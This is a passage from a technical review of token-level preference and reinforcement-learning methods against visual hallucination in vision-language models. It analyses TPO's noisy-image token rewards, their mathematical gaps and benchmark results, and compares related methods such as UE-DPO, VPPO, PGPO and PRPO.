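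Other work from 2026 detects errors in what a model says about an image. *HaloProbe* (2026) uses a token-level detector in beam search or to post-process the model's output. With LLaVA-1.5, it raised accuracy on AMBER's relation questions from 67.4% to 81.2% and on its attribute questions from 75.1% to 88.1%. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) builds a lightweight detector from an analysis of how individual tokens relate to the image. Perceval, from *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, is the closest to the training methods above. It extracts an answer's claims about the image, checks each one and returns those with perceptual errors. Reinforcement learning then uses these as token-level feedback.

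All these detectors need labelled errors from people, stronger models or synthetic edits. *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (TPO), by Gu, Wang and colleagues, instead derives token rewards by comparing the model's own predictions with an intact image and with a corrupted one. Other methods use similar measures of visual dependence as training weights.

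## Token rewards computed from a corrupted image

TPO runs the LVLM over each answer twice, once with the real image and once with a noisy copy, and compares its scores for each token. If "red" scores much higher with the real image, the word probably depends on what the image shows. Gu and colleagues wanted to focus DPO on these "visual-anchored tokens", which they consider especially prone to hallucination. They published the method in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2025.

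TPO still relies on human work. It trains on about 5,000 human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V and leaves out only the labels that mark the corrected passages. A word-by-word comparison of the two answers in each pair would recover most of those labels, but people still have to do the harder work of finding the mistakes and writing the corrections. Gu and colleagues report no results for TPO on pairs from any other source.

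### From a noisy image to a token score

The noisy copy $v_c$ is a weighted sum of the original image $v$ and random noise ε:

$$v_c = \sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\; v + \sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\;\epsilon$$

The number of noise steps, *k*, can go up to 999, and the weight on the original shrinks as *k* grows. The paper defines $\bar\xi_k$ as the product of the amounts of noise added at each step. These amounts are all below 0.005, so their product would be close to zero and the copy would be almost pure noise at any setting. Gu and colleagues must have intended the usual formula from diffusion models (image generators that learn to remove noise), which multiplies one minus each amount, because they describe the copy at zero steps as nearly intact. With that formula, their default of 500 steps gives 0.86 times the image plus 0.50 times the noise. They say this leaves the general outline of the scene but hides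 the details.

The model then processes the answer with each image and outputs a logit for every token. A logit is the raw number from which the model computes a token's probability:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of token *j*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. TPO's score for a token in the answer is its logit with the clean image minus its logit with the noisy one:

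$$s_i = z_i(v) - z_i(v_c)$$

Suppose "red" has a logit of 21.0 with the clean photograph and 19.2 with the noisy one, which gives a score of 1.8. The "of" in "a bowl of broccoli" might have logits of 24.0 and 23.8, a score of only 0.2, because the model can predict it almost entirely from the preceding words.

Gu and colleagues checked this on the reference answers of MMHal-Bench. With the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, nouns and adjectives had an average score of 1.83, about twice the 0.90 average for all other tokens. The score therefore distinguishes descriptive words to some extent.

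### From the score to the loss

TPO converts the score into a reward *c*, using a different formula for each side of the pair:

$$c_i = \begin{cases} a + \sigma(s_i) & \text{in the chosen answer} \\ a + 1 - \sigma(s_i) & \text{in the rejected answer} \end{cases}$$

With the default *a* = 0.5, the reward lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and equals 1 when the noise makes no difference to the token. The table gives the average scores that Gu and colleagues measured on the reference answers before and after training.

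| Score *s* | Where it comes from | *c* if chosen | *c* if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Other tokens, before training | 1.211 | 0.789 |
| 1.83 | Nouns and adjectives, before training | 1.362 | 0.638 |
| 4.87 | Other tokens, after training | 1.492 | 0.508 |
| 5.72 | Nouns and adjectives, after training | 1.497 | 0.503 |

The policy and the frozen reference model each have their own scores, and so their own rewards $c^\theta$ and $c^{\text{ref}}$. TPO adds the log of their ratio to each token's term in the DPO margin. With $\ell_i$ again standing for the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of a token,

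$$\text{margin} = \beta \sum_{i \in y_w} \Big(\ell_i + \log\frac{c_i^{\theta}}{c_i^{\text{ref}}}\Big) - \beta \sum_{i \in y_l} \Big(\ell_i + \log\frac{c_i^{\theta}}{c_i^{\text{ref}}}\Big)$$

and the loss is −log σ(margin), as in DPO.

Suppose a token scores 1.83 under the reference model and 5.72 under the policy. In the chosen answer, its extra term is log(1.497/1.362) = 0.095. In the rejected answer, it is log(0.503/0.638) = −0.238, which the formula subtracts. With β = 0.1, the token adds 0.0095 to the margin if it is in the chosen answer and 0.0238 if it is in the rejected one. The loss therefore rewards a higher score in both answers. Gu and colleagues intended this to make all the text depend more on the image.

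### Gaps in the derivation

Gu and colleagues derive this loss by adapting the original DPO proof. They multiply an answer's *c* values together, treat the product as a second distribution $\pi^v$ over answers, and put $\pi \cdot \pi^v$ wherever DPO has $\pi$. The objections below come from analyzing the published formulas and are not findings from the paper.

The product of *c* values is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all possible answers. For one-token answers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the sum would be between 16,000 and 48,000. DPO's proof relies on a KL divergence reaching its minimum of zero when two distributions match, which no longer holds for quantities with different sums.

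Rescaling the products is not guaranteed to solve this problem, because the formula for *c* depends on whether an answer is marked as chosen or rejected. With a single formula, the rescaling constants would depend only on the image and question, so they would cancel between the two answers just as Z does. With two formulas, the same sentence has one value of $\pi^v$ when chosen and another when rejected, and Z sums over countless answers that are neither. The chosen and rejected answers would therefore need different partition functions, which are not guaranteed to cancel. TPO's loss is better understood as DPO with an added incentive, which may work without such a proof, as the anchor loss does.

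Some of the printed formulas also contain errors. The KL term has a plus sign where the next step needs a product. The first version of the loss uses the reference model's *c* values twice for the rejected answer, so they cancel. The paper then splits log σ(A + B) into log σ(A) + log σ(B), but the two are not equal. If A and B are both 1, the loss is 0.127 before the split and 0.627 after. The second part also has the wrong sign, so minimising it would lower the scores that TPO is meant to raise.

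The last printed version of the formula adds the rejected answer's sum instead of subtracting it. Training on that version would make the rejected answer more probable. The trained models improve on several benchmarks, so the code presumably subtracts the sum, in line with the reward formula earlier in the paper.

It is also unclear whether gradients pass through *c*, meaning whether training adjusts the model to change *c* or treats *c* as a fixed number at each step. Gu and colleagues write that the extra term encourages *s* to increase, which it can do directly only if gradients pass through *c*. The large rise in the scores also suggests that they do. In *TPO*, the guide to their official code, Gu, Wang and colleagues list separate functions for chosen and rejected answers, which fits the two formulas for *c*, but they don't specify how the gradients work. If the program treated *c* as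 fixed, the extra term would only change how strongly each pair counts.

### Why the reward doesn't reweight tokens

The method's description suggests that TPO gives descriptive words a larger share of the DPO update. It doesn't, because log *c* is added to the token's log-ratio instead of multiplying it. For a token in the chosen answer, the direction in which training pushes the model is

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(y_i) + \frac{d \log c_i}{d s_i}\,\nabla s_i$$

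multiplied by the usual factor for the whole pair. The first part is the ordinary DPO update, and it has a weight of 1 for "red" and for "of" alike. A method that really reweighted tokens would put *c* in front of $\ell_i$, as RLHF-V does with its factor of 5 for corrected passages. *TGDPO* (2025) takes another route for text-only models and lets each token move away from the reference model by an amount that depends on its reward. It reports win rates up to 7.5 points above DPO's on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that doesn't measure visual hallucination.

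The second part of TPO's update does differ between tokens, but it favours the wrong ones. In the chosen answer, the slope of log *c* is 0.170 at a score of 0.90, which is typical of function words, and 0.087 at 1.83, which is typical of nouns and adjectives. The typical function word therefore gets about twice as strong a push towards a higher score. The order is the same in the rejected answer, where the slopes are 0.260 and 0.187 in absolute value. At a score of 5.72 the slope in the chosen answer is only 0.002, so a token that already depends heavily on the image gets almost no further push. These figures are for tokens with average scores, and individual words vary, but the push is always weak for tokens with high scores.

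With edited pairs, the words before the first correction also no longer cancel exactly under TPO. They have the same score *s* in both answers, but TPO gives them a different reward in each, and raising *s* increases the margin on both sides.

This effect can be estimated for a shared opening of 40 tokens, 16 of them nouns or adjectives. If the tokens' scores rise from their averages before training to their averages after it, each noun or adjective contributes 0.332 and each other token 0.650. With β = 0.1, the opening adds about 2.1 to the margin, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.117 even if the model has learned nothing about the corrected words. The factor σ(−margin) drops from 0.5 to 0.11, which weakens the DPO update for the correction.

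The two parts of the loss can conflict on hallucinated words. Suppose the rejected answer contains "a blue cup" and the photograph shows a red one. A well-grounded model should give "blue" a lower probability with the clear photograph than with a noisy copy, which would make the word's score negative. DPO correctly lowers the probability of "blue" with the clear photograph, but TPO's extra term rewards a higher score for "blue".

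The model can satisfy both DPO and the extra term by making "blue" even less likely with the noisy copy. But if "red" and "blue" were the only possible words and the noise had no effect on "blue", the extra term would outweigh DPO's push on the clean-image logits once the probability of "blue" exceeded 87.5%. Language priors produce this kind of hallucination, a confident guess that doesn't depend on the image.

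### A score that can rise without any change in the output

Using raw logits creates another problem. Adding the same number to every logit changes the score but not the probabilities, because it multiplies every term in the probability formula by the same factor.

Suppose the logits with the clean photograph are 10 for "red" and 9 for "blue". If these are the only two words, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. With the noisy copy, the logit for "red" is 8.2, so its score is 10 − 8.2 = 1.8. If training then raises both clean-image logits by 4, to 14 and 13, the probabilities are still 73% and 27%, but the score of "red" rises to 5.8 and its reward in the chosen answer rises from 1.36 to almost 1.50. The model is rewarded as if it depended more on the image, although it would write the same text.

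Log-probabilities avoid this problem because they include the normalising term:

$$\log p_i(v) - \log p_i(v_c) = s_i - \Big(\log \sum_k e^{z_k(v)} - \log \sum_k e^{z_k(v_c)}\Big)$$

Adding the same constant to every clean-image logit changes $s_i$ and the first sum by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. M3ID, the decoding method described earlier, compares log-probabilities in this way.

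An LVLM may not be able to shift all its logits exactly equally, because it computes each one from the same internal state and a fixed vector for that token. If these vectors share a component, moving the internal state along it would raise most logits together. The loss encourages this because it improves the margin without disturbing the probabilities that DPO controls.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL

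Gu and colleagues trained three models with DPO and TPO on the same pairs. The AMBER column gives accuracy on the yes/no questions, and the MMHal-Bench column gives numbers of answers, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Model and training | AMBER accuracy | MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers out of 96 | HallusionBench, original images | HallusionBench, edited images | HallusionBench, all questions |
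|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before training | 71.7% | 59 | 42.6% | 41.2% | 47.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 77.5% | 56 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TPO | 79.3% | 49 | 41.8% | 48.4% | 50.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, before training | 71.3% | 51 | 44.4% | 36.5% | 46.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DPO | 83.2% | 49 | 45.5% | 43.5% | 50.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, TPO | 83.9% | 44 | 44.4% | 46.1% | 50.9% |
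| Qwen2-VL-7B, before training | 86.5% | 28 | 67.0% | 48.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, DPO | 86.5% | 27 | 67.3% | 49.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, TPO | 86.4% | 18 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 65.2% |

On the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, TPO gives 7, 5 and 9 fewer hallucinated answers than DPO across the three models. None of these differences is convincing alone. For example, if the difference of 7 came from 13 answers that improved and 6 that got worse, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.17. The agreement across models makes a real effect more likely, although all three answered the same questions. The average grade is also higher with TPO (4.2, compared with 3.7 for DPO, on Qwen2-VL), so the drop in hallucinations probably isn't only due to less informative answers.

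The paper's headline improvements are relative gains over the models before preference training, such as 20.4% for F1 on AMBER. Ordinary DPO achieves most of that gain. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, F1 rose from 73.1 to 86.9 with DPO and to 88.0 with TPO.

On HallusionBench, Gu and colleagues put the most emphasis on the edited images, where memorized knowledge helps least. The smaller LLaVA answered 48.4% of the edited-image questions correctly after TPO, up from 41.2% before training. The percentages fit a set of 430 questions, so the gain is 31 answers, which makes this result more reliable than the one on MMHal-Bench.

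The paper also describes a slight improvement on the original images, but accuracy there fell from 42.6% to 41.8% for the smaller LLaVA model and didn't change for the larger one. Both LLaVA models score close to 50% overall, about the same as random yes/no answers. At that level, a change in how often a model answers "yes" could raise accuracy on one set of images and lower it on the other. Question-pair accuracy would help rule this out, but the paper doesn't report it.

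For descriptions, Gu and colleagues plot 10 minus the CHAIR score on AMBER. Subtracting the plotted values from 10 gives the percentage of mentioned objects that were hallucinated. For the smaller LLaVA, it fell from 7.4% to 5.8% with DPO and 5.6% with TPO. For Qwen2-VL, it was 6.7% before training, 6.8% with DPO and 5.4% with TPO. Gu and colleagues don't report coverage, so shorter descriptions could explain some of the improvement.

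TPO also did better than RLHF-V's weighted loss, which uses the human labels for the corrected passages. On the smaller LLaVA, RLHF-V reached 74.8% on AMBER and gave 58 hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench, slightly worse than plain DPO on both. The RLHF-V runs follow the training settings of the original RLHF-V paper, so the comparison doesn't show that using a noisy image works better than using human labels.

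V-DPO, which trains on images repainted by a generator, scored 51.6% on all HallusionBench questions, compared with 50.2% for TPO, but did worse than TPO on AMBER and MMHal-Bench. The V-DPO figures come from earlier work. VCD (visual contrastive decoding) needs no training and uses the difference between a clean and a distorted image while the model writes. It gave 52 hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench, only three more than TPO, but hardly changed accuracy on AMBER (71.8%).

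The models largely kept their general ability. The smaller LLaVA improved on all four general benchmarks in the study. The larger one fell from 73.1 to 72.8 on LLaVA-Bench, the same score as with DPO.

DPO may have been a weak baseline in these experiments. Both methods used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, and Gu and colleagues report no separate tuning for DPO. For Qwen2-VL, the rate was 5 × 10⁻⁹, and DPO hardly changed the model. TPO's extra term supplies an additional gradient, so a higher rate for DPO might close part of the gap. Every run used the same random seed, 42, so the variation between runs is unknown.

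On eight A100 GPUs, TPO took 1 hour 57 minutes to train the smaller LLaVA (about 15.6 GPU-hours), 39% longer than DPO, which took 1 hour 24 minutes (about 11.2 GPU-hours). Almost all the extra time is spent computing logits for the noisy images, because the program adds the noise while preparing the data. Training with TPO does not make the model slower to answer.

### Changing the noise and reversing the reward

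The ablations give a better idea of where TPO's gains come from. All the runs below use the smaller LLaVA.

| Training | AMBER accuracy | MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers out of 96 | HallusionBench, original images | HallusionBench, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.5% | 56 | 37.4% | 37.2% |
| TPO, 0 noise steps | 77.6% | 56 | 44.4% | 45.4% |
| TPO, 250 steps | 79.0% | 51 | 43.5% | 46.1% |
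| TPO, 500 steps (default) | 79.3% | 49 | 41.8% | 48.4% |
| TPO, 750 steps | 79.3% | 50 | 41.8% | 48.1% |
| TPO, 999 steps | 79.2% | 50 | 41.8% | 47.7% |
| TPO, white image | 78.0% | 53 | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| TPO, reversed reward | 75.3% | 62 | 42.4% | 45.6% |

At zero steps, the "noisy" copy is almost identical to the original. The first entry in the noise schedule still changes each pixel by about one brightness level out of 256, and Gu and colleagues explain that converting the image to numbers and back loses a little more. If the two images were identical, every score would be zero and TPO would be the same as DPO.

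The zero-step run matches DPO on AMBER and MMHal-Bench, but on HallusionBench it scores 7 points higher than DPO on the original images and 8 points higher on the edited ones. Gu and colleagues present this as a sign that TPO works even without added noise. But the contrast between two nearly identical images can hardly have taught the model to use the picture. Some other difference between the DPO and TPO programs may be responsible, or HallusionBench scores may vary a lot from run to run.

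The zero-step run is therefore a better baseline than DPO for judging what the noise contributes. Increasing the noise from 0 to 500 steps raised accuracy on AMBER by 1.7 points and reduced the number of hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench by seven. The model also answered 13 more questions correctly on HallusionBench's edited images, but about 12 fewer on the originals. This pattern is consistent with the model relying less on memory, but a general shift in its yes/no answers would produce the same result.

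The amount of noise matters little beyond 250 steps. Gu and colleagues argue that 500 steps works best because the model can still recognize the scene but misses the details. But results are nearly as good at 999 steps, where the copy contains only 0.29 times the image and 0.96 times the noise, which would leave hardly any of the scene visible. A plain white image, which shows none of the scene, does clearly worse on AMBER and slightly worse on MMHal-Bench. The benefit may therefore come partly from the noise itself, for instance because the model learns to react to its texture.

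Reversing the reward swaps the formulas for the chosen and rejected answers, so training pushes the scores down instead of up. The resulting model did worse than DPO on AMBER and worse than the untrained model on MMHal-Bench, where it gave 62 hallucinated answers compared with the untrained model's 59. These results are the paper's best evidence that the direction of the reward matters.

On HallusionBench's edited images, though, the reversed reward scored 45.6%, 8.4 points above DPO and 4.4 points above the untrained model. It kept three quarters of TPO's lead over DPO on these questions, even though it discouraged the visual dependence that is supposed to produce that lead. One possible reason is that both versions can enlarge the margin by changing the scores, which weakens the DPO update that had lowered accuracy on HallusionBench. That would explain a return towards the model's original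 41.2%, but not why accuracy rose above it.

Applying the reward to only one of the two answers also worked. The model gave 54 hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench with the reward on the chosen answer alone, and 51 with it on the rejected answer alone. AMBER accuracy was within 0.2 points of the full method in both cases. The conflict over hallucinated words in rejected answers therefore did not obviously hurt results on these benchmarks.

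Gu and colleagues chose *a* = 0.5 so that a token unaffected by the noise has a reward of 1, which they take to mean that the reward has no effect. But the loss uses the ratio between the policy's reward and the reference model's, and this ratio is 1 whenever the token's score is the same under both models, whatever the value of *a*. The experiments show no clear advantage over *a* = 1. On MMHal-Bench, there were 49 hallucinated answers with *a* = 0.5, 47 with *a* = 1 and 54 with *a* = 0. Accuracy on AMBER was almost the same with 0.5 and 1.

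### Whether the words depend more on the image

The scores were much higher after training. The table compares the smaller LLaVA's average scores on MMHal-Bench for the reference answers and the model's own answers.

| Text | Model | Nouns and adjectives | Other tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Before training | 1.83 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reference answers | After TPO | 5.72 | 4.87 | 0.85 |
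| The model's own answers | Before training | 1.48 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| The model's own answers | After TPO | 5.67 | 4.59 | 1.08 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that TPO improves the alignment between the words and the image. If it had done so selectively, the scores of descriptive words should have risen more than those of words such as "of" and "the". On the reference answers, where the text is the same before and after training, the scores of nouns and adjectives rose by 3.89 and those of other tokens by 3.97, so the gap between the groups narrowed slightly. The gap widened in the model's own answers, but those texts differ before and after training, so the words in each group may have changed too.

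The scores rise by about 4 for every kind of token, which is what a uniform shift of the logits would produce. The probabilities could instead have really changed this much, but that seems unlikely for ordinary function words. A score of 4.87 would mean that the noise makes a typical function word about 130 times less probable, even though the preceding text often makes the word obvious. That would suggest that the model's predictions break down on noisy images. The model would then depend more on having a clean image, but wouldn't necessarily describe the image more accurately.

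The loss also rewards high scores directly, so their rise mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Evidence for grounding has to come from a measure that the loss doesn't optimise.

Attention is one such measure. An LVLM gives earlier tokens different weights when it computes the next one, and Gu and colleagues added up the weights on the image. On MMHal-Bench, the total rose from 0.14 before training to 0.17 after TPO. They report no measure of variation, and they give no figure for DPO, so the increase may not be specific to TPO. Attention is also limited as evidence. In one of their examples, LLaVA had high attention weights on the image at several descriptive words before training but still hallucinated details such as a USB port or cable.

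A more direct test would compare the right word with a wrong one. At the point where the answer names the cup's colour, the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue" should be larger with a clean photograph of a red cup than with the noisy copy. If the cup is blue, the difference should be smaller with the clean photograph. A uniform shift in the logits would cancel out, and a model that merely did badly on noisy images would not be expected to favour the right colour. Gu and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they didn't shuffle the scores among an answer's tokens to see whether it matters which words get which reward.

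## Other token signals that need no labels

TPO computes its token scores using a noisy copy of the image, and the scores can rise without any change in what the model writes. Other methods also choose which tokens in an answer get the most weight in training, without labels on individual words. A few use preference training, but most of the recent ones use reinforcement learning on questions with a known answer. Two of those reinforcement learning studies tested whether it matters which tokens get the extra weight.

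### Scores from the vision encoder and from the layers

FiSAO takes its token scores from the LVLM's own vision encoder. The encoder is separate from the language model, so the language prior should affect its scores less. These scores have limits, though, as Qiu and colleagues found with CLIP, and they can't help correct errors about details the encoder doesn't capture.

*Anchor-Final Self-Supervision Drives Hallucination-Aware Optimization in Large Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) introduces AFS, a method that uses signals from inside the language model. The model computes each token in a stack of layers. AFS reads a provisional prediction partway through the stack and compares it with the final one. It selects visually descriptive tokens, sorts tokens by whether they are likely hallucinations, and uses reinforcement learning to bring the two predictions closer together.

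AFS reduced hallucination in captions without lowering recall, so the improvement did not come just from leaving things out. It also made answers about whether an object is present more reliable. But the signal offers little correction when layers make the same mistake, as when the language prior makes "fork" the top choice in an early layer and the last layer keeps it. The signal should therefore work best on hallucinations that appear or disappear between layers.

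### More weight on what the model misses

TPO rewards words that depend on the image. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that emphasising these words mostly teaches a model what it can already see. In their example, a picture shows a man and some ships, and the model's word for the man responds to the image but its word for the ships does not. They want training to put more emphasis on the ships.

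Their method, UE-DPO, still corrupts the image, with the same kind of noise as TPO. It uses the noisy copy only to find out what the model would guess. Let $\hat y_i$ be the model's top choice for token *i* with the noisy image $v'$. The uncertainty about the actual token $y_i$ is

$$u_i = z_{\hat y_i}(v) - z_{y_i}(v)$$

where both logits come from the clear image $v$. Suppose the chosen answer has "red" and the model guesses "blue" when it sees only noise. If the clear photograph gives "blue" a logit of 11 and "red" 10, $u$ is 1, so the guess still wins even when the model can see the cup. If the logits are 10 and 14, $u$ is −4 and the model has learned the colour. Adding the same number to every logit leaves $u$ unchanged, so this measure avoids one of the weaknesses of TPO's score.

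In the chosen answer, UE-DPO considers the 40% of tokens whose logits gain least from the clear image and multiplies the log-probabilities of the uncertain ones by up to 1.3. In the rejected answer, it considers the 40% that gain most and multiplies the log-probabilities of the uncertain ones by as little as 0.7, to avoid unlearning visual knowledge contained in a bad answer. The multiplier is fixed at each step, so unlike TPO's reward, it directly changes how strongly the model learns from each token.

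| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | AMBER, answers with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 34.7% |
| RLHF-V pairs, DPO | 60% | 22.9% |
| RLHF-V pairs, weights on the rejected answer only | 55% | 21.7% |
| RLHF-V pairs, weights on the chosen answer only | 50% | 17.1% |
| RLHF-V pairs, UE-DPO | 48% | 17.4% |
| RLAIF-V pairs, DPO | 38% | 13.4% |
| RLAIF-V pairs, UE-DPO | 37% | 12.5% |

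Nearly all the benefit comes from the chosen answer. The weights also help much less with RLAIF-V's pairs, where the model wrote both answers. Switching to those pairs lowered plain DPO's AMBER rate by 9.5 points, and changing the weights then lowered it by only 0.9 more.

On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 43.2% to 30.6% with DPO and to 16.7% with UE-DPO. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions also fell, from 90.0% to 86.2% with DPO and to 85.1% with UE-DPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the model becoming more cautious and answering "yes" less often. They don't report coverage, so they don't rule out that the same caution also shortened its descriptions.

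The loss applies the token weights to the policy's log-probabilities but not to the reference model's, so a pair can start with a nonzero margin, which makes the role of the weights harder to judge. If "red" has a probability of 20% under both models and a weight of 1.2, it adds 0.1 × 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.032 to the margin before any training. A rejected token with the same probability and a weight of 0.8 also adds −0.032. Twenty such tokens would start the pair at a margin of −0.64. The factor σ(−margin), which scales the gradient, would then start at about 0.66 instead of 0.5, so the whole pair would train harder and for longer. Assigning the same weights to randomly chosen tokens would separate this effect from the effect of which tokens are chosen.

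### GRPO and one reward per answer

GRPO, which BALTO adapts for text, needs no preference pairs. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 to 16, and a program checks each final result. A correct answer gets a reward $R$ of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The advantage of answer *i* is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative advantage. A clipping rule stops the update for a token once its probability has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the answer. DAPO, a common refinement, loosens this limit for probability increases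 and changes how training samples questions.

Both methods share DPO's credit-assignment problem. A geometry solution may contain hundreds of tokens, but only a few give a length or an angle from the diagram. A model can also misread the diagram and still reach the right number, and GRPO then rewards the misreading.

### Visual dependence as a weight

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, turned visual dependence into a filter on these updates. They compare the model's whole prediction for a token under the real image $v$ with its prediction under an uninformative version $v'$, using a KL divergence:

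$$D_i = \sum_{w} p_i(w \mid v)\,\log\frac{p_i(w \mid v)}{p_i(w \mid v')}$$

The sum runs over every word $w$ in the vocabulary. Suppose "red" and "blue" are the only candidates for the cup's colour, with probabilities of 90% and 10% with the real photograph and 30% and 70% with the masked one. $D$ is then 0.9 × log 3 + 0.1 × log(1/7) = 0.79. If "of" has a probability of 98% with the photograph and 97% without it, $D$ is only 0.002. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change $D$.

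$D$ scores a position in the text regardless of which word the model picks there, so the position still scores 0.79 if the model writes "blue". The measure therefore shows that the image affected the prediction, but not that the model used it correctly.

Huang and colleagues measured $D$ in solutions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote for MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams. The number of tokens dropped roughly exponentially as $D$ rose, and the tokens with the highest $D$ were mostly numbers, geometric terms and logical connectives. A minority of solutions relied on the diagram much more than the average one.

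Their algorithm, VPPO (Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization), updates only the 40% of tokens with the highest dependence in each answer. It also multiplies each answer's advantage by a factor that starts at 0.9 and grows with the answer's average dependence. They trained on about 39,000 reasoning problems and tested on eight benchmarks of mathematics, logic and other subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.3% before training, 53.1% with GRPO, 55.0% with DAPO and 57.5% with VPPO. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 57.0% to 63.5% with DAPO and 64.6% with VPPO. The reported gain of 19.2 points compares VPPO with the 7B model before this training, and ordinary reinforcement learning with DAPO gains 16.7 points over the same baseline.

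An experiment with different filters is more informative. It leaves out the factor for whole answers and changes only which tokens receive updates:

| Tokens updated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (DAPO) | 55.0% |
| Random 40% | 54.8% |
| 40% with the most uncertain predictions | 55.7% |
| 20% with the most uncertain predictions | 56.0% |
| 40% with the highest visual dependence | 57.1% |

The random filter rules out one explanation that Huang and colleagues offer for VPPO's gain. They derive that VPPO reduces the variance of the update to roughly 40% of its former value, because it sums over 40% of the tokens. Selecting a random 40% would reduce the variance by about as much, yet it did not help. The gain must come from which tokens are chosen, and choosing them by dependence worked better than choosing them by uncertainty.

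### How concentrated the dependence is

*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, November 2026) measured how unevenly visual dependence was spread across 1,050,423 tokens that a model wrote for geometry problems. 33,180 of them, or 3.2%, accounted for 74.1% of the total visual dependence, so the average token in this group depended on the image almost 90 times as much as the average token outside it.

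They also tested whether these tokens carry specific content from the picture. They removed the image and gave the model its own earlier answers to simple questions about the diagram, such as the length marked on a side, then replaced those answers with conflicting ones. The switch changed the predictions for the image-sensitive tokens more than 17 times as much as for the rest. The original answers made those tokens about 46% more probable than the conflicting ones did. If the tokens were sensitive only to the absence of an image, changing the stated facts would probably have had little effect on them. The test shows that the tokens are consistent with the model's own reading of the diagram, which may be wrong.

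VPPO works best with 40% of tokens, which is odd if so few tokens carry most of the dependence on the image. Most of those tokens must depend on the image only slightly. The filter may help partly by dropping the tokens that depend on the image least, or the model may need updates on some of the surrounding reasoning to use the visual tokens.

### Softer weights and a different reference

*Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) replaces VPPO's cut-off with graded weights. Its method, PGPO (Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization), removes the image for the comparison instead of masking it. It compresses each token's $D$ with a logarithm, then rescales the results so that the lowest token in the answer scores 0 and the highest scores 1. Tokens below 0.4 get a weight between 0 and 1, and tokens above it get one between 1 and 3. PGPO then rescales the weights to average 1.

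For example, take four tokens with a $D$ of 0.8, 0.1, 0.002 and 0.002. Their scores are 1, 0.16, 0 and 0, and their final weights are 3.53, 0.47, 0 and 0. The weights still total 4, so the method moves credit between tokens without making the overall update larger. One drawback is that scores are relative to the answer, so some token scores 1 and gets the largest weight even in an answer that hardly used the image.

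Ye and colleagues report that PGPO outperformed VPPO, the next best method, on seven reasoning benchmarks. They also report that in captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, truthful object words had a higher average dependence than hallucinated ones, as one would expect if hallucinations come largely from the language prior. A difference in averages doesn't mean that dependence can identify individual hallucinations, and Ye and colleagues call dependence only a possible proxy.

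This finding seems at odds with UE-DPO, which gives more weight to tokens with low dependence, but the two methods train on different text. In UE-DPO, people or a stronger model have checked the chosen answer that contains the weighted tokens, so a low-dependence token is usually correct and the model can learn to recognize what the token describes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, so a low-dependence token may be a lucky guess, and strengthening it would reinforce guessing.

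### When high dependence means a brittle prediction

A large change in the prediction may also have nothing to do with what the image shows. *PRPO* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measured how much each token's prediction changed under a black mask over the picture and under slight pixel noise that left the content intact. Most tokens' predictions changed little in either case, but those of a substantial group, which the paper calls "brittle anchors", changed a lot in both. Weighting tokens by image dependence alone would reinforce brittle anchors, even though such noise can alter them.

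PRPO (Perception-Reinforced Policy Optimization) discounts them. If $D$ is the divergence under the mask and $D'$ the divergence under slight noise, the corrected score is

$$D \cdot \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{D'}{D + \eta}\Big)$$

where η is a small constant. Ignoring η, a token with a $D$ of 0.8 keeps a score of 0.7 if $D'$ is 0.1, but only 0.2 if $D'$ is 0.6, and nothing if $D'$ is 0.8 or more. The objection applies to TPO's scores too.

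PRPO then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the score into a weight between 0.1 and 4. Because dependence is skewed, the weights vary less across tokens than this range suggests. Suppose the curve's midpoint is at a score of 0.1, since most tokens score below that. With the published steepness, a token with no dependence gets a weight of about 1.9, and a token with a score of 0.8 gets 3.2.

The stability test helped modestly. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy across the study's benchmarks was 62.5% for the full method, 61.2% without the test and 60.2% without the curve. The choice of constants mattered more. Lowering the curve's maximum from 4 to 2 reduced accuracy by 4 points, and raising it to 6 reduced it by 3. Li and colleagues say that dropping the stability test increases hallucination in long reasoning chains, but the experiment measured only the accuracy of final answers.

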